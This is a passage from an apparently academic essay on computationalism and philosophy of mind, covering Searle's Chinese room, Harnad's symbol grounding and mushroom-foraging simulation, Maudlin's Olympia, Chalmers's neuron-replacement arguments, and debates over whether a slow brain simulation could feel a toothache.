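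Embodied models can be stricter still, because they can specify the physical kind of input and output. If the output has to be a muscle contraction, no rock or wall will qualify. Shagrir points out that a robot with metal arms won't qualify either, even if its internal organisation is exactly like a person's. A theory that defines a computation partly by the details of human nerves and muscles also excludes Putnam's octopus, even though functionalism was meant to cover octopus pain.

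Piccinini's less restrictive proposal identifies a system's inputs and outputs by how they interact with its immediate surroundings, such as a keyboard and a screen, or sense receptors and muscle fibres. Shagrir finds this reasonable, but thinks it must give up either the claim that computation alone is enough for a mind or some of the independence from particular materials. Describing the output as "moving the arm", whatever the arm is made of, might keep that independence, but it brings back the ambiguity in Shagrir's voltage gate. If an arm moves slightly at 4 volts and fully at 8, we can count the slight movement as either 0 or 1, so the same device again performs two computations.

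## Whether interaction with the world gives symbols meaning

Even if philosophers agreed on which computation a device performs, they could still disagree about what its symbols stand for. The parity machine's 1s don't have to stand for anything, but a belief that it is raining is about the rain. Philosophers call being about something "intentionality". Searle argued that no program can produce it. Many defenders of interactive and embodied models reply that it comes from a system's interaction with the world.

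### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) targeted a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A program like Schank's stored general information about restaurants as well as the story, so it could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story.

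Searle imagines doing the program's work himself, in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can identify the characters only by their shapes. The rules tell him which characters to pass out in response to the third batch. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions", and they call the characters he passes out "answers". His answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he does not know that they are about a hamburger.

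The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program consists only of rules for manipulating symbols by their shapes.
2. A person could follow any such rules without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. If running a program were enough for understanding, anyone who ran it would understand.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding.

In the article's abstract, Searle adds that certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality. It follows that brains don't produce it just by running a program, and that anything else with intentionality must have causal powers equal to a brain's. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards people as machines that do. He also allows that Martians with quite different chemistry might think, and compares this to the question of whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

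The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the third premise is false. On this view, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a part of someone can have an ability that the person lacks. For example, a person's immune system can recognise a virus the person has never heard of. Searle's better answer is that the only evidence that the system understands is its program and correct output, and that by this standard a stomach might understand things too, since we can also describe it as processing information. The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands, but it doesn't explain what connects any of the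 characters with hamburgers.

### The robot reply

The robot reply offers such a connection by putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can walk about, hammer nails and eat. The computer's symbols would then depend on things around the robot and affect them.

Searle first points out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that cognition is more than formal symbol manipulation, because the reply adds causal relations with the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He follows the same kind of rules as before and learns nothing about hamburgers or nails.

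This second answer again relies on the third premise, because the man's ignorance wouldn't show that the robot is ignorant if the robot could understand things the man doesn't. But its other point, that the program receives only more symbols whatever is in front of the camera, holds even if the systems reply is right. Wegner's kind of interaction makes no difference here, because the original room could already hold a conversation in which each question depended on the last answer.

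Searle agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person and we knew nothing else about it, we couldn't resist crediting it with intentionality. He thinks we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. We credit dogs and apes with mental states partly because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and partly because their eyes, noses and skin are made of stuff like ours. But if neuroscientists explained everything a dog does without mentioning its beliefs, few people would conclude that it had none. Searle would say that the dog's neurons, unlike the program, have the right causal powers, but he doesn't identify what property of neurons gives them these powers.

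### Grounding symbols in the senses

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) accepts Searle's conclusion about pure symbol systems and proposes what else a mind needs. He compares such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. This would be hard for a person who already knew another language, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar. It would be impossible for someone with no first language, because every definition leads only to more characters. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols can get their meaning from something other than more symbols.

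Harnad thinks it is too easy to reply that we need only connect the symbols to the world "in the right way", because finding horses, for example, is most of the work. His own proposal has three levels:

- **Iconic representations** are internal copies of the patterns that things produce on the senses. By comparing them, a creature can tell whether two horses look alike.
- **Categorical representations** keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things a creature might confuse with them, such as donkeys. A neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections, and attach a name to the category.
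- **Symbolic representations** combine the names. If "horse" and "stripes" already have sensory categories, then "zebra" can mean "horse with stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could use this description to recognise one.

Harnad doesn't think a sensory connection is enough for meaning. An icon of a horse doesn't mean a horse any more than a camera's image does, and a name that a creature only produces when it sees a horse is part of an "inert taxonomy". The name becomes a symbol when it can combine with others to make statements. His theory therefore keeps the combinations in Fodor's inner language but gives its basic words a different source. The zebra is a favourable example, though, and it is much less clear which sensory categories would combine to give us "seven" or "perhaps".

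Harnad can reply to Searle that the man inside the robot does only part of the robot's work, because the robot also uses icons and categories, which are not symbols. But the man could also calculate what a neural network does, using a list of numbers from the camera. Harnad admits in a footnote that if such a simulation could do everything the network does, the network would be just a special kind of symbolic model. The difference between symbolic and non-symbolic processing is therefore a weak basis for a reply. Harnad could better appeal to the system's history, because it learned to use "horse" by dealing with horses.

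He proposes two tests for whether symbols have meaning. We must be able to interpret them systematically, and the system must be able to distinguish, identify and describe the things they stand for. He says passing both tests does not guarantee that we have captured subjective meaning, though he thinks a system with the full range of human abilities would be as close as we could get.

### Learning about mushrooms

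In his chapter in Scheutz's collection, Harnad develops the idea that people ground some symbols by trial and error, which he calls "sensorimotor toil", and acquire others from what people tell them, which he calls "symbolic theft". Cangelosi and Harnad compared the two in a simulated world of mushrooms in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*.

| Mushroom | Correct response |
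|---|---|
| Plain | Do nothing |
| Black spots | Eat it |
| Dark stalk | Mark the place |
| Black spots and dark stalk | Eat it, mark the place and return later |

Each world was a grid of 400 squares with ten mushrooms of each kind. The mushrooms also varied in three features that the foragers had to learn to ignore. A forager was a small neural network whose inputs were the direction of the nearest mushroom, its five features and any call the forager heard. Its outputs controlled its movements, its response to the mushroom and its own calls. Each generation had 100 foragers, and the best 20 had five offspring each. The offspring inherited slightly altered versions of their parents' initial connections, but not what their parents had learned.

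For the first 200 generations, all the foragers learned to eat and mark mushrooms, and to make the calls EAT and MARK, by having their errors corrected. From then on, each forager also learned, in a second stage of life, when to return to a mushroom. The toilers learned this from the mushrooms' features. The thieves, which received no information about the features, learned from the calls that EAT and MARK together indicated a mushroom worth returning to.

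Over ten runs, the best 20 thieves returned correctly to an average of 54.7 mushrooms, and the best 20 toilers to 44.1. In ten more runs, Cangelosi and Harnad started with equal numbers of each and let them compete to reproduce. Within ten generations, all the foragers were thieves.

The thieves learned through corrections, just as the toilers did, and not from a description in the ordinary sense. Their task was easier because the calls they heard already left out the irrelevant features, while a toiler had to find the two relevant features among five. But a person who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes can recognise one without a course of corrections.

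The calls were also reliable, and the caller lost nothing by making them. In a footnote, Cangelosi and Harnad report unpublished student projects in which mushrooms were scarce and a forager that called risked losing its mushroom to a thief. Under those conditions, toil was more successful than theft, and the foragers stopped calling. Cangelosi and Harnad describe their simulation as a "3-bit toy world" and say that only larger models can show whether its results apply to human language.

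The result is even weaker evidence about meaning. Every thief had first learned to eat and mark by toil, so the comparison doesn't show whether this grounding helped. A network that had never learned to eat or mark might have learned just as easily to return when it received both signals. The simulation supports the claim that learners save effort by using categories someone else has already worked out, but it doesn't test the assumption that the calls mean anything to the foragers.

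### Taking responsibility for getting things right

When a forager made the wrong call, the call was wrong by the programmers' standard. The philosopher John Haugeland sets a stricter condition for meaning in *Authentic intentionality* (Haugeland, 2002), another chapter in Scheutz's collection. He argues that cognition presupposes intentionality, so if cognition is computation, computation must presuppose it too.

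Haugeland explained his condition in an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). He distinguishes original intentionality, which a thing has in its own right, from derivative intentionality, which it gets from something else that already has it. A road map, for example, is about a region because people use it that way. Haugeland thinks that to explain original intentionality, we must explain how anything can be right or wrong about things in a way that depends on the things themselves.

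Haugeland's example is science. A theory allows only some of the results that an experiment could have, so theory and observation can conflict. A scientist has to "give a damn" about such conflicts, and Haugeland calls this concern ordinary responsibility. When repeated efforts to resolve a conflict fail, scientists need a deeper responsibility, a willingness to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. He thinks human intentionality requires that at least some people sometimes take this deeper responsibility.

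Haugeland is confident that computers can't do this. People can refuse to follow a rule, but a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. Someone might object that a person who refuses an order is only following a higher-priority rule, such as a rule of conscience. Haugeland calls this "absurd, and even vile", but gives little argument against it. A brain can't refuse to obey the laws of chemistry either, and he doesn't think this prevents people from taking responsibility.

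A more common objection is that Haugeland's condition excludes animals. A dog barking up the wrong tree seems to mistakenly believe that a cat is there, although it has no theory to give up. The same is true of a young child looking for a toy in the wrong box. Science is an unusual way of finding things out, so it would be surprising if every belief depended on scientists' commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also suggests that a sophisticated robot might have dog-level beliefs and desires without understanding language.

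Toribio revises Haugeland's view by adding a category between mechanical faults and errors for which someone is responsible. In "mindless misrepresentation", a system that is working properly gets something wrong but isn't responsible for the mistake. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet seems a good example, since nothing is wrong with its eyes or tongue. This fits Fred Dretske's principle, quoted in Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, that a system has something like meaning only if it can get things wrong. We can accept that principle and still keep Haugeland's two kinds of responsibility as an account of what scientists, and perhaps only people, can do.

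### Whether the room covers every program

Petters and Jung accept that Searle's Chinese room argument shows the limits of closed computation, in which a program receives a finite input, works alone and returns an output. They accept that it also works against some interactive programs. But they argue that Searle can extend his conclusion to all programs only by using the Church-Turing thesis to reduce every program to a closed one. Since the thesis covers only functions from inputs to outputs, they say, we should examine other programs case by case. They are most hopeful about a program that analyses its own workings and so creates a kind of internal meaning.

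Searle would deny that his argument needs the Church-Turing thesis. He based his 1980 generalisation on the premise that a person could follow any formal rules without understanding the symbols. He applied this premise to a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, even if many such programs run in parallel. In his example, a man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and the right Chinese answers come out. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thinks it absurd to say that he and the pipes together do.

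Petters and Jung's concessions make Searle's premise hard to reject. They agree that a Turing machine could simulate each elementary step of the processes they describe, so a person could carry out each step too. The man in the room could respond to messages as they arrived, consult a clock, roll dice and read his own rule book. He could take turns between several processes, although he couldn't run them all at once or process images as fast as a camera supplies them. If meaning required speed or simultaneity, the physical machine would matter as well as its rules. Petters and Jung suggest that richer formalisms may require particular hardware. But if meaning depended on the hardware, the program alone wouldn't be enough to produce it, which is Searle's conclusion.

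Self-analysis does give some symbols a subject. If a program counts its own rules and stores the number, it is natural to say that the number is about the rules, much as Smith's directory entry is about a file on the same disk. But this doesn't help with symbols that are supposed to be about hamburgers. The man could study his rule book and learn which character usually follows another, and still not know that any of them refers to food.

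### Contact and correction

Piccinini gives interaction a central role in explaining meaning. In his account, described in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, brains acquire representations by learning through the body and its interactions with the environment. He says a complete account of intentionality still needs much more work. Harnad gives a similar account of basic symbols. Searle and Haugeland think interaction supplies only causal contact and that meaning needs something more. Searle thinks this is something biological, while Haugeland thinks it is a commitment to getting things right.

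Contact with the world is certainly not enough by itself to give symbols meaning. A thermostat is in contact with a room's temperature, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that if this were true, a theory of belief could no longer distinguish minds from thermostats. Brooks's can-collecting robot had more varied contact with the world, but its hand would close on anything that came between its fingers.

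Unlike a thermostat, a creature that learns from its mistakes has a standard, however simple, by which its responses can be wrong. The programmers set this standard for the simulated foragers, while for a real animal it would come from the harm that poison does. Having such a standard is less than Haugeland asks for, but more than causal contact.

Interaction may still leave the meaning of a symbol unclear. In the mushroom world, every spotted mushroom is good to eat and no other mushroom is. EAT could therefore mean "spotted" or "edible", and no experience a forager has there could favour either meaning. A creature that came across a poisonous spotted mushroom might learn to separate the two. If it also looked for such cases, and changed its categories when they failed, it would be doing in a small way what Haugeland's scientists do. So a theory based on interaction can include part of Haugeland's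 standard without treating every animal as a scientist. Searle's biological requirement is harder to add, because he says that brains have the necessary powers but not what those powers are.

### What the program no longer settles

Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, discusses Fodor's example of two computers that go through exactly the same internal steps, though one simulates the Six Day War of 1967 and the other a game of chess. If symbols get their meaning from interaction, the difference between tanks and chess pieces must lie in how people use the computers or what the computers are connected to. If meaning requires biology or responsibility, the symbols in both computers may have no meaning of their own. On either view, the program doesn't determine what the symbols are about.

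A program's surroundings can even affect whether its answer is right. Rapaport takes another example from Michael Rescorla, a program that finds the largest number that divides two others exactly. Given the numerals 115 and 20, it prints 5, which is correct in ordinary notation. People who counted in base 13 would read the same numerals as our 187 and 26, whose largest common divisor is 1. The program would follow the same rules for them and still print 5, which would be wrong.

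Rapaport himself rejects Searle's conclusion. In his theory of "syntactic semantics", understanding a word consists of relations between symbols inside the mind, including symbols that come from the senses. The program would then determine meaning after all, but Rapaport has to explain why a bigger network of symbols avoids the problem with Harnad's dictionary.

Other computationalists could count a system's connections to the world as part of its computation, as wide computationalists do with pencil and paper. Searle warned that redefining the thesis to include whatever produces cognition would give up the precise claim that mental processes are operations on formal symbols. A more modest option is to say that the program explains how one thought leads to another, while the world determines what the thoughts are about. A program could still explain why someone who thinks that an animal is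 a zebra concludes that it has stripes, but running the same program would no longer be enough to have the same thought.

Harnad's model also loses some independence from hardware. The sensory categories attached to its symbols help determine how the system uses them, so there is no separate level of software that we could move to another machine with its meaning intact. Suppose a robot learned "horse" through a camera, and we copied only its symbols into a robot whose only sensor was sonar. The second robot could still work out that a zebra is a horse with stripes, but it would have no way to recognize either animal.

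## What these models imply for consciousness

A robot could recognise horses, think about them correctly and still feel nothing. Philosophers call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be it. Their usual examples of conscious experiences are pains, tickles and the look of a colour. Computational functionalism about consciousness is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for such experiences. But two systems can carry out the same computation in one sense of "computation" and different computations in another, so the view is incomplete until its supporters say which sense they mean.

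Suppose a team scans the brain of someone with a toothache and writes a program that simulates every neuron in it. A single processor runs the program and updates a million neurons a second. With 100 billion neurons, one round of updates takes about 28 hours. If each round stands for a millisecond of brain activity, a second of toothache takes just over three years to simulate. The simulation has no body, so a file supplies the signals that a body would have sent.

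If consciousness depends only on function, a simulation of the brain on a serial processor is conscious, because it gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs. So is an enormous table that lists the brain's response to every possible series of signals, though few functionalists would want to call a table conscious. If the process matters too, the table is ruled out because it has no parts that correspond to neurons. The simulation still qualifies, because it has such parts and they affect each other in the right way, even though the processor updates them one at a time. If the process must also take place in a body and in real time, the simulation is ruled out as well.

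Functionalists disagree about which of these answers is right. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of functionalism, each of which treats a different level of organisation as critical for consciousness. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) acknowledges that the exact meaning of "computational" in the thesis is unclear, and leaves clarifying it to future work.

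### Maudlin's idle machinery

Functionalists usually say that the process matters, since a theory based only on inputs and outputs would be a form of behaviourism. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argued that this leads to a contradiction. He thought that a computational theory of consciousness needs three claims:

1. Any machine that runs a certain program on a certain tape has a certain experience while it does so.
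2. Nothing has that experience unless it is carrying out a nontrivial computation.
3. What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period, so an idle object that has no effect on the activity makes no difference.

Maudlin starts with a clockwork machine, Klara, that runs the program for a toothache. Its tape is a row of water troughs, in which a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. He then designs a second machine, Olympia, that runs the same program with as little activity as possible:

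1. Rearrange the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them. Where Klara returns to a trough, connect a second trough to it by a pipe and put that one in the row.
2. Build an arm that moves along the row once, filling and emptying troughs exactly as Klara did. The arm never checks what is in them, so on its own it computes nothing of interest.
3. Put a float in each trough that will move only if the water is not at the level it had when Klara reached that point.
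4. Chain each float to a spare copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds in the state that Klara was in at that point. If the float moves, it pulls out the block, the arm stops and the copy takes over.

Olympia responds to every possible tape as Klara would, so it runs the same program. But on the toothache tape only the arm is active and the copies never start, so removing them leaves the activity unchanged. The first claim implies that Olympia had a toothache with the copies attached, and the second implies that the arm alone has none. The third implies that removing the copies can't have made a difference, so the three claims can't all be true.

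We don't even have to remove them. Maudlin imagines that the chains slowly rust as Olympia runs the program again and again. Eventually they become too weak to pull out the blocks. Nothing moves differently from then on, but Olympia no longer runs the program, so the toothache would have to stop.

A computationalist could say that the arm is computing after all, because only what actually happens matters. But then Putnam's rock would count as computing too. Chalmers excluded the rock by requiring that a system would also respond correctly to other inputs, but under that requirement, whether Olympia has a toothache depends on machinery that does nothing during the run.

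A computationalist could accept this and give up the third claim. Maudlin thinks the consequences would be unacceptable, and gives an example from neuroscience. Two perfect recordings of a person's brain show the same neurons firing in the same pattern on two occasions. Between the recordings, someone cut a connection that played no part in either episode. A computationalist would have to allow that the person might have been conscious the first time and not the second. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* defends the requirement about other inputs, partly by arguing against thought experiments in which chips replace neurons, but those thought experiments are among the main supports for functionalism.

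Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, offers a reply with fewer drawbacks. He argues that the activity of a computation depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that implements it, so extra structure isn't required. On this kind of account, Klara computes because its gears are disposed to respond to the water and do respond to it. Olympia's arm has no such disposition, and hanging idle copies beside it would not give it one. Another reply, *Conscious Computations*, similarly distinguishes the algorithm for a function from the computations a machine actually carries out.

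This comes close to Maudlin's own conclusion. He allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, but he denies that running a program is enough for consciousness, because a program specifies only what would follow from what. A machine can meet that specification even if its parts have no active influence on each other.

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) describe a case in which the active parts do influence each other. They simulated a network of five neurons with two input nodes. Green light switched on both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light made only one fire. They recorded each neuron's voltage under green light, then attached a voltage clamp, which injects current whenever the neuron departs from the recording. When they presented green light again, the neurons followed the recording on their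 own, so the clamps injected nothing. Under red light, the clamps would have forced the neurons into the green pattern, so the network could no longer respond differently to different colours. Gidon and colleagues conclude that if consciousness is computation, a device that does nothing can alter or abolish it.

The paradox depends on counting the clamps as part of the system. The neurons are still disposed to respond to red light even though the clamps prevent the response, just as a vase packed in foam is still fragile even though it would not break if dropped. Gidon and colleagues include the clamps because they change which states the network can reach. A functionalist who draws the boundary around the neurons can say that the computation and the experience both continue, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either boundary.

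### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the main positive argument that two systems with the same organisation, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences. By organisation he means roughly what a combinatorial-state automaton describes, which is how each part's state depends on the inputs and on the earlier states of all the parts. The grain is fine enough if the organisation at that level determines everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient.

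Chalmers argues that a silicon copy of you with the same organisation would have the same experiences. Suppose instead that it would have none. Surgeons could turn you into this copy by replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. Your experience would then either disappear suddenly, when a single neuron was replaced, or fade. Suppose it fades while you are at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. Halfway through the replacement there is someone, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who sees only a pale pink. Joe still says and believes that the uniforms are bright red, because his organisation hasn't changed. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes your experience would not fade.

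His second argument considers whether the chips would change experiences rather than remove them, so that your copy sees blue where you see red. Between you and the copy, there must be two stages that differ in no more than a tenth of the brain but produce clearly different experiences. Surgeons could install the chips for that tenth beside your own neurons, with a switch between the two. Your experience would change each time they flipped the switch, but you would never notice.

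Chalmers does not regard these arguments as proofs. Ned Block objects that they beg the question, an objection Seth (2025) takes up in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. If experience depends on what a brain is made of, it would change during the operation, and someone's experience can change without their noticing. Chalmers admits that a real subject would certainly report no change. The subject's organisation guarantees that report whatever happens to the experience, so the report is worthless as evidence. The arguments show that his opponents must accept a strange gap between experience and judgement, but they do not rule out such a gap.

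Other critics doubt that a chip could do a neuron's job. Seth cites Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain and passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful chemicals. Chalmers answers that his principle applies only to systems with the same organisation. If no chip can reproduce a neuron's organisation, that doesn't make the principle false, but it means the principle doesn't apply to chips. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is even compatible with laws of nature that allow only systems made of neurons and similar cells to be conscious. Anyone who uses it to defend silicon minds must therefore also show that silicon can reproduce the organisation of neurons.

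### From many neurons to one worker

Chalmers extends the argument to a system that does one thing at a time. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who keep written records of each component's state. Fewer and fewer people share the tasks, until one person does all the work. He thinks the experience would survive but wouldn't belong to that person, much as the man in Searle's room need not have the understanding that the system has.

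The move to a single worker is harder to justify than the move from a neuron to a chip. A worker who takes over a second job must either work twice as fast or keep the rest of the brain waiting. By the time one worker has 100 billion jobs, the system will almost certainly run too slowly to control a body, and surgeons could not swap a part of it into a normal brain. Chalmers notices this gap and replies that we could slow down the original system to match, and that it would be arbitrary if speed changed experiences when nothing else could.

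Slowing every event equally preserves their relative timing, but processing them one at a time does not. Suppose a neuron fires only when pulses from two others reach it within two milliseconds of each other. In the brain, the pulses arrive together. In the simulation, the processor gives each pulse a time label and compares the labels, so the neuron fires when it should even though the pulses are processed at different times.

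We can't use Chalmers's test for the right grain to decide whether simultaneity matters, because a concurrent system and a single worker that carries out the same steps in turn are disposed to produce the same responses, apart from their speed. His definition of organisation also refers only to earlier and later states, so it suits a system that advances in rounds, such as the Blums' Conscious Turing Machine with its central clock, better than it suits a brain. A functionalist who relies on simultaneity to solve the binding problem would have to include it in the organisation, and the single worker would then fail to preserve that organisation.

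### Biological computation

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think that brains compute, but differently from digital computers. Their account in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) gives biological computation three properties. It is hybrid, because discrete events such as the firing of a neuron both shape and depend on continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. It is scale-inseparable, because no level separates the algorithm from the hardware, so changing the implementation changes the computation. It is metabolically grounded, because a shortage of energy affects what a brain can represent and how it learns.

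Milinkovic and Aru conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of computation, better programs for digital computers may never produce it. Engineers would need a new kind of physical machine, though it would not have to be made of carbon.

The second property can be partly measured. Seth describes methods for testing whether a high-level description of a system is closed, meaning that knowing the finer details would not improve its predictions. Engineers design ordinary computers to be closed in this sense, which is why programmers can ignore the voltages. If neuroscientists found that no description above the level of molecules was closed, it would be hard to argue that the brain runs a separable program.

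Such a finding would still not connect the three properties with experience. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) repeats a question from the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who asks why consciousness should require these properties when motor control doesn't. The neurons that keep us upright are as hybrid and short of energy as any others, yet engineers have built digital controllers for walking robots. Milinkovic and Aru could answer that we judge motor control by its results, and that experience is not a result of that kind. They would then need a further argument that the three properties produce experience, in addition to describing how brains work.

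### Seth's case for life

Seth doubts that brains compute at all, and makes a case for biological naturalism, by which he means the view that only living things can be conscious. His argument starts with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the wrong predictions. Conscious perception is the brain's current best guess about what causes those signals. Some of the predictions are about the body, and these mainly serve to control its condition and so keep it alive. Seth suggests this is why emotions feel good or bad, while the things we see appear as objects in space.

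Seth then argues that this control has no lowest level. Each cell, including each neuron, constantly rebuilds itself and maintains its boundary. He describes this with the free energy principle, according to which a living system stays within the states it can survive by keeping a quantity called free energy low. Under certain assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction errors. If so, perceiving and staying alive are parts of one continuous process, and we can't remove the living material and keep the perception. He adds that some living things may not be conscious, and that life need not be based on carbon.

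The argument is stronger as an explanation of human experience than as a condition on all experience. Seth distinguishes the two, and says it is easier to defend the view that we can understand consciousness only in light of our nature as living systems. Fear may well feel as it does because it helps keep us alive, but it doesn't follow that a thing that isn't alive can't feel. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. *Steam-engine naturalism*, another response, finds Seth's use of predictive processing and the free energy principle problematic. One contributor to *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a LessWrong forum discussion, thinks that the free energy principle, if correct, makes it more likely that today's language models are conscious.

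Much of the dispute is about what a simulation can do. Seth points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates the weather. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Both are right, and Seth agrees that simulating a computation is enough to carry it out. But we can't tell whether experience is more like rain or more like addition without already knowing whether computation is enough for experience. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly argues that simulated bodily regulation is physically different from real regulation, but that this difference alone doesn't show that consciousness needs the real thing.

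### Mortal computation

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary method to configure programmable chips. According to Seth, some of the resulting designs worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton later called computations "mortal" if they rely on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware and so die with it. Ordinary software, by contrast, is immortal because another machine can run it.

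Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, tries to prove that if computational functionalism is true, consciousness is a mortal computation. He defines an immortal computation as one built out of a set of reference computations, such as the instructions that a type of processor can carry out. His argument runs as follows:

1. If computational functionalism is true, there is some computation that every system capable of feeling pain can carry out.
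2. Some animals can feel pain but can't be programmed, because they can't carry out the instruction set of any computer.
3. A system that can carry out an immortal computation can also carry out its reference computations.
4. All programs are immortal, and their reference computations are instruction sets.
5. Therefore the computation for pain is not a program.

Since programmers can write a program for any Turing computation, the computation for pain isn't a Turing computation either. Kleiner takes every immortal computation to be a Turing computation, so he concludes that this one must be mortal.

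The third premise is false on any reading that would support the conclusion. A push switch that turns a lamp on and off alternates between two states, and a laptop can run a program that does the same by loading, comparing and storing numbers. By the third premise, the switch should be able to load, compare and store numbers too. It can't, so the same reasoning would prove that no program can alternate between two states. Kleiner could reply that the laptop and the switch carry out different computations because they go through different steps. But then two laptops with different instruction sets would too, and software would no longer be independent of hardware in the way his definition was meant to capture.

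Kleiner also concedes that an immortal computation might be able to realise a mortal one, in which case a program could be conscious even if consciousness is a mortal computation. Seth thinks this depends on how we interpret computational functionalism. If only the computation's overall behaviour matters, a good enough simulation should be conscious. If the exact computation matters, the simulation might not be conscious, because it would carry out a different computation.

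Seth also argues from energy use. A digital computer has to keep correcting errors so that every 1 stays a 1, and the energy this takes grows with the size of the program. He infers that brains, which use very little energy, can't be running immortal computations. This may be a good reason to think that evolution didn't produce digital brains. But a functionalist can reply that a machine that wastes energy may still carry out the computation that matters for consciousness, just as Asimo walks despite using far more energy than the Cornell robot.

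### A toothache that takes three years

These positions give different answers about the simulation on one slow processor.

| View | Could the simulation have a toothache? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Yes | Every neuron has a counterpart, and the counterparts depend on each other in the right way. |
| Functionalism that requires simultaneity | No | The processor updates one neuron at a time. |
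| Maudlin | Possibly | Running the program isn't enough, but the physical activity might be. |
| Milinkovic and Aru | Probably not | The program is separable from the hardware, and a shortage of energy doesn't shape it. |
| Seth | No, if biological naturalism is true | Nothing in the computer is alive. |
| Kleiner | Only if immortal computations can realise mortal ones | The program is immortal. |

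Slowness alone matters little in most of these views. Maudlin considers a computer that goes through one cycle every thousand years and lies in pieces for the other 999. He finds it exceedingly odd to suppose that such a machine has an experience, but can't turn this into an objection. His argument about Olympia doesn't exclude the slow simulation either. The processor reads the stored value of one neuron before it changes the value of the next, so it resembles Klara rather than Olympia, whose arm moves the same way regardless of the water.

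The missing body is a more serious problem. Seth thinks the body matters because it regulates itself, which a file of recorded signals does not do. Movement isn't necessary, since people have vivid experiences while they lie still and dream, but their bodies go on regulating themselves. The team could add a simulated heart, jaw and tooth that respond to the simulated brain and run at the same slow speed, so that every signal arrives on time by the simulation's own clock. Supporters of embodied computation would have to decide whether this supplies a body or only a description of one. Seth would say that the simulated heart isn't alive, just as simulated rain isn't wet.

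We can't settle the matter by asking the simulation, because an accurate program will report a toothache whichever of these views is correct.

If the simulation can feel pain, we have a reason not to run it. Running it would hurt someone on Chalmers's view, but not on Seth's. Gidon and colleagues accept that we would have obligations even to a machine that might be conscious. But they think the greater danger is to credit machines with experiences they lack, because concern for the machines could then harm people. This seems right about a chatbot trained to sound human, but less convincing about the simulation, which copies the structure of a brain that was in pain as well as its reports of pain.

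Even someone who agrees with Chalmers has to work out how much pain there is. His principle implies that the toothache would feel a second long, although the processor takes three years to compute it. The number of toothaches is harder to determine. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* mentions the "slicing" problem, that one computation might divide into several, each with its own experience. If the team built the processor with two identical circuits running in step to guard against faults, a functionalist would need to say whether there was one toothache or two.
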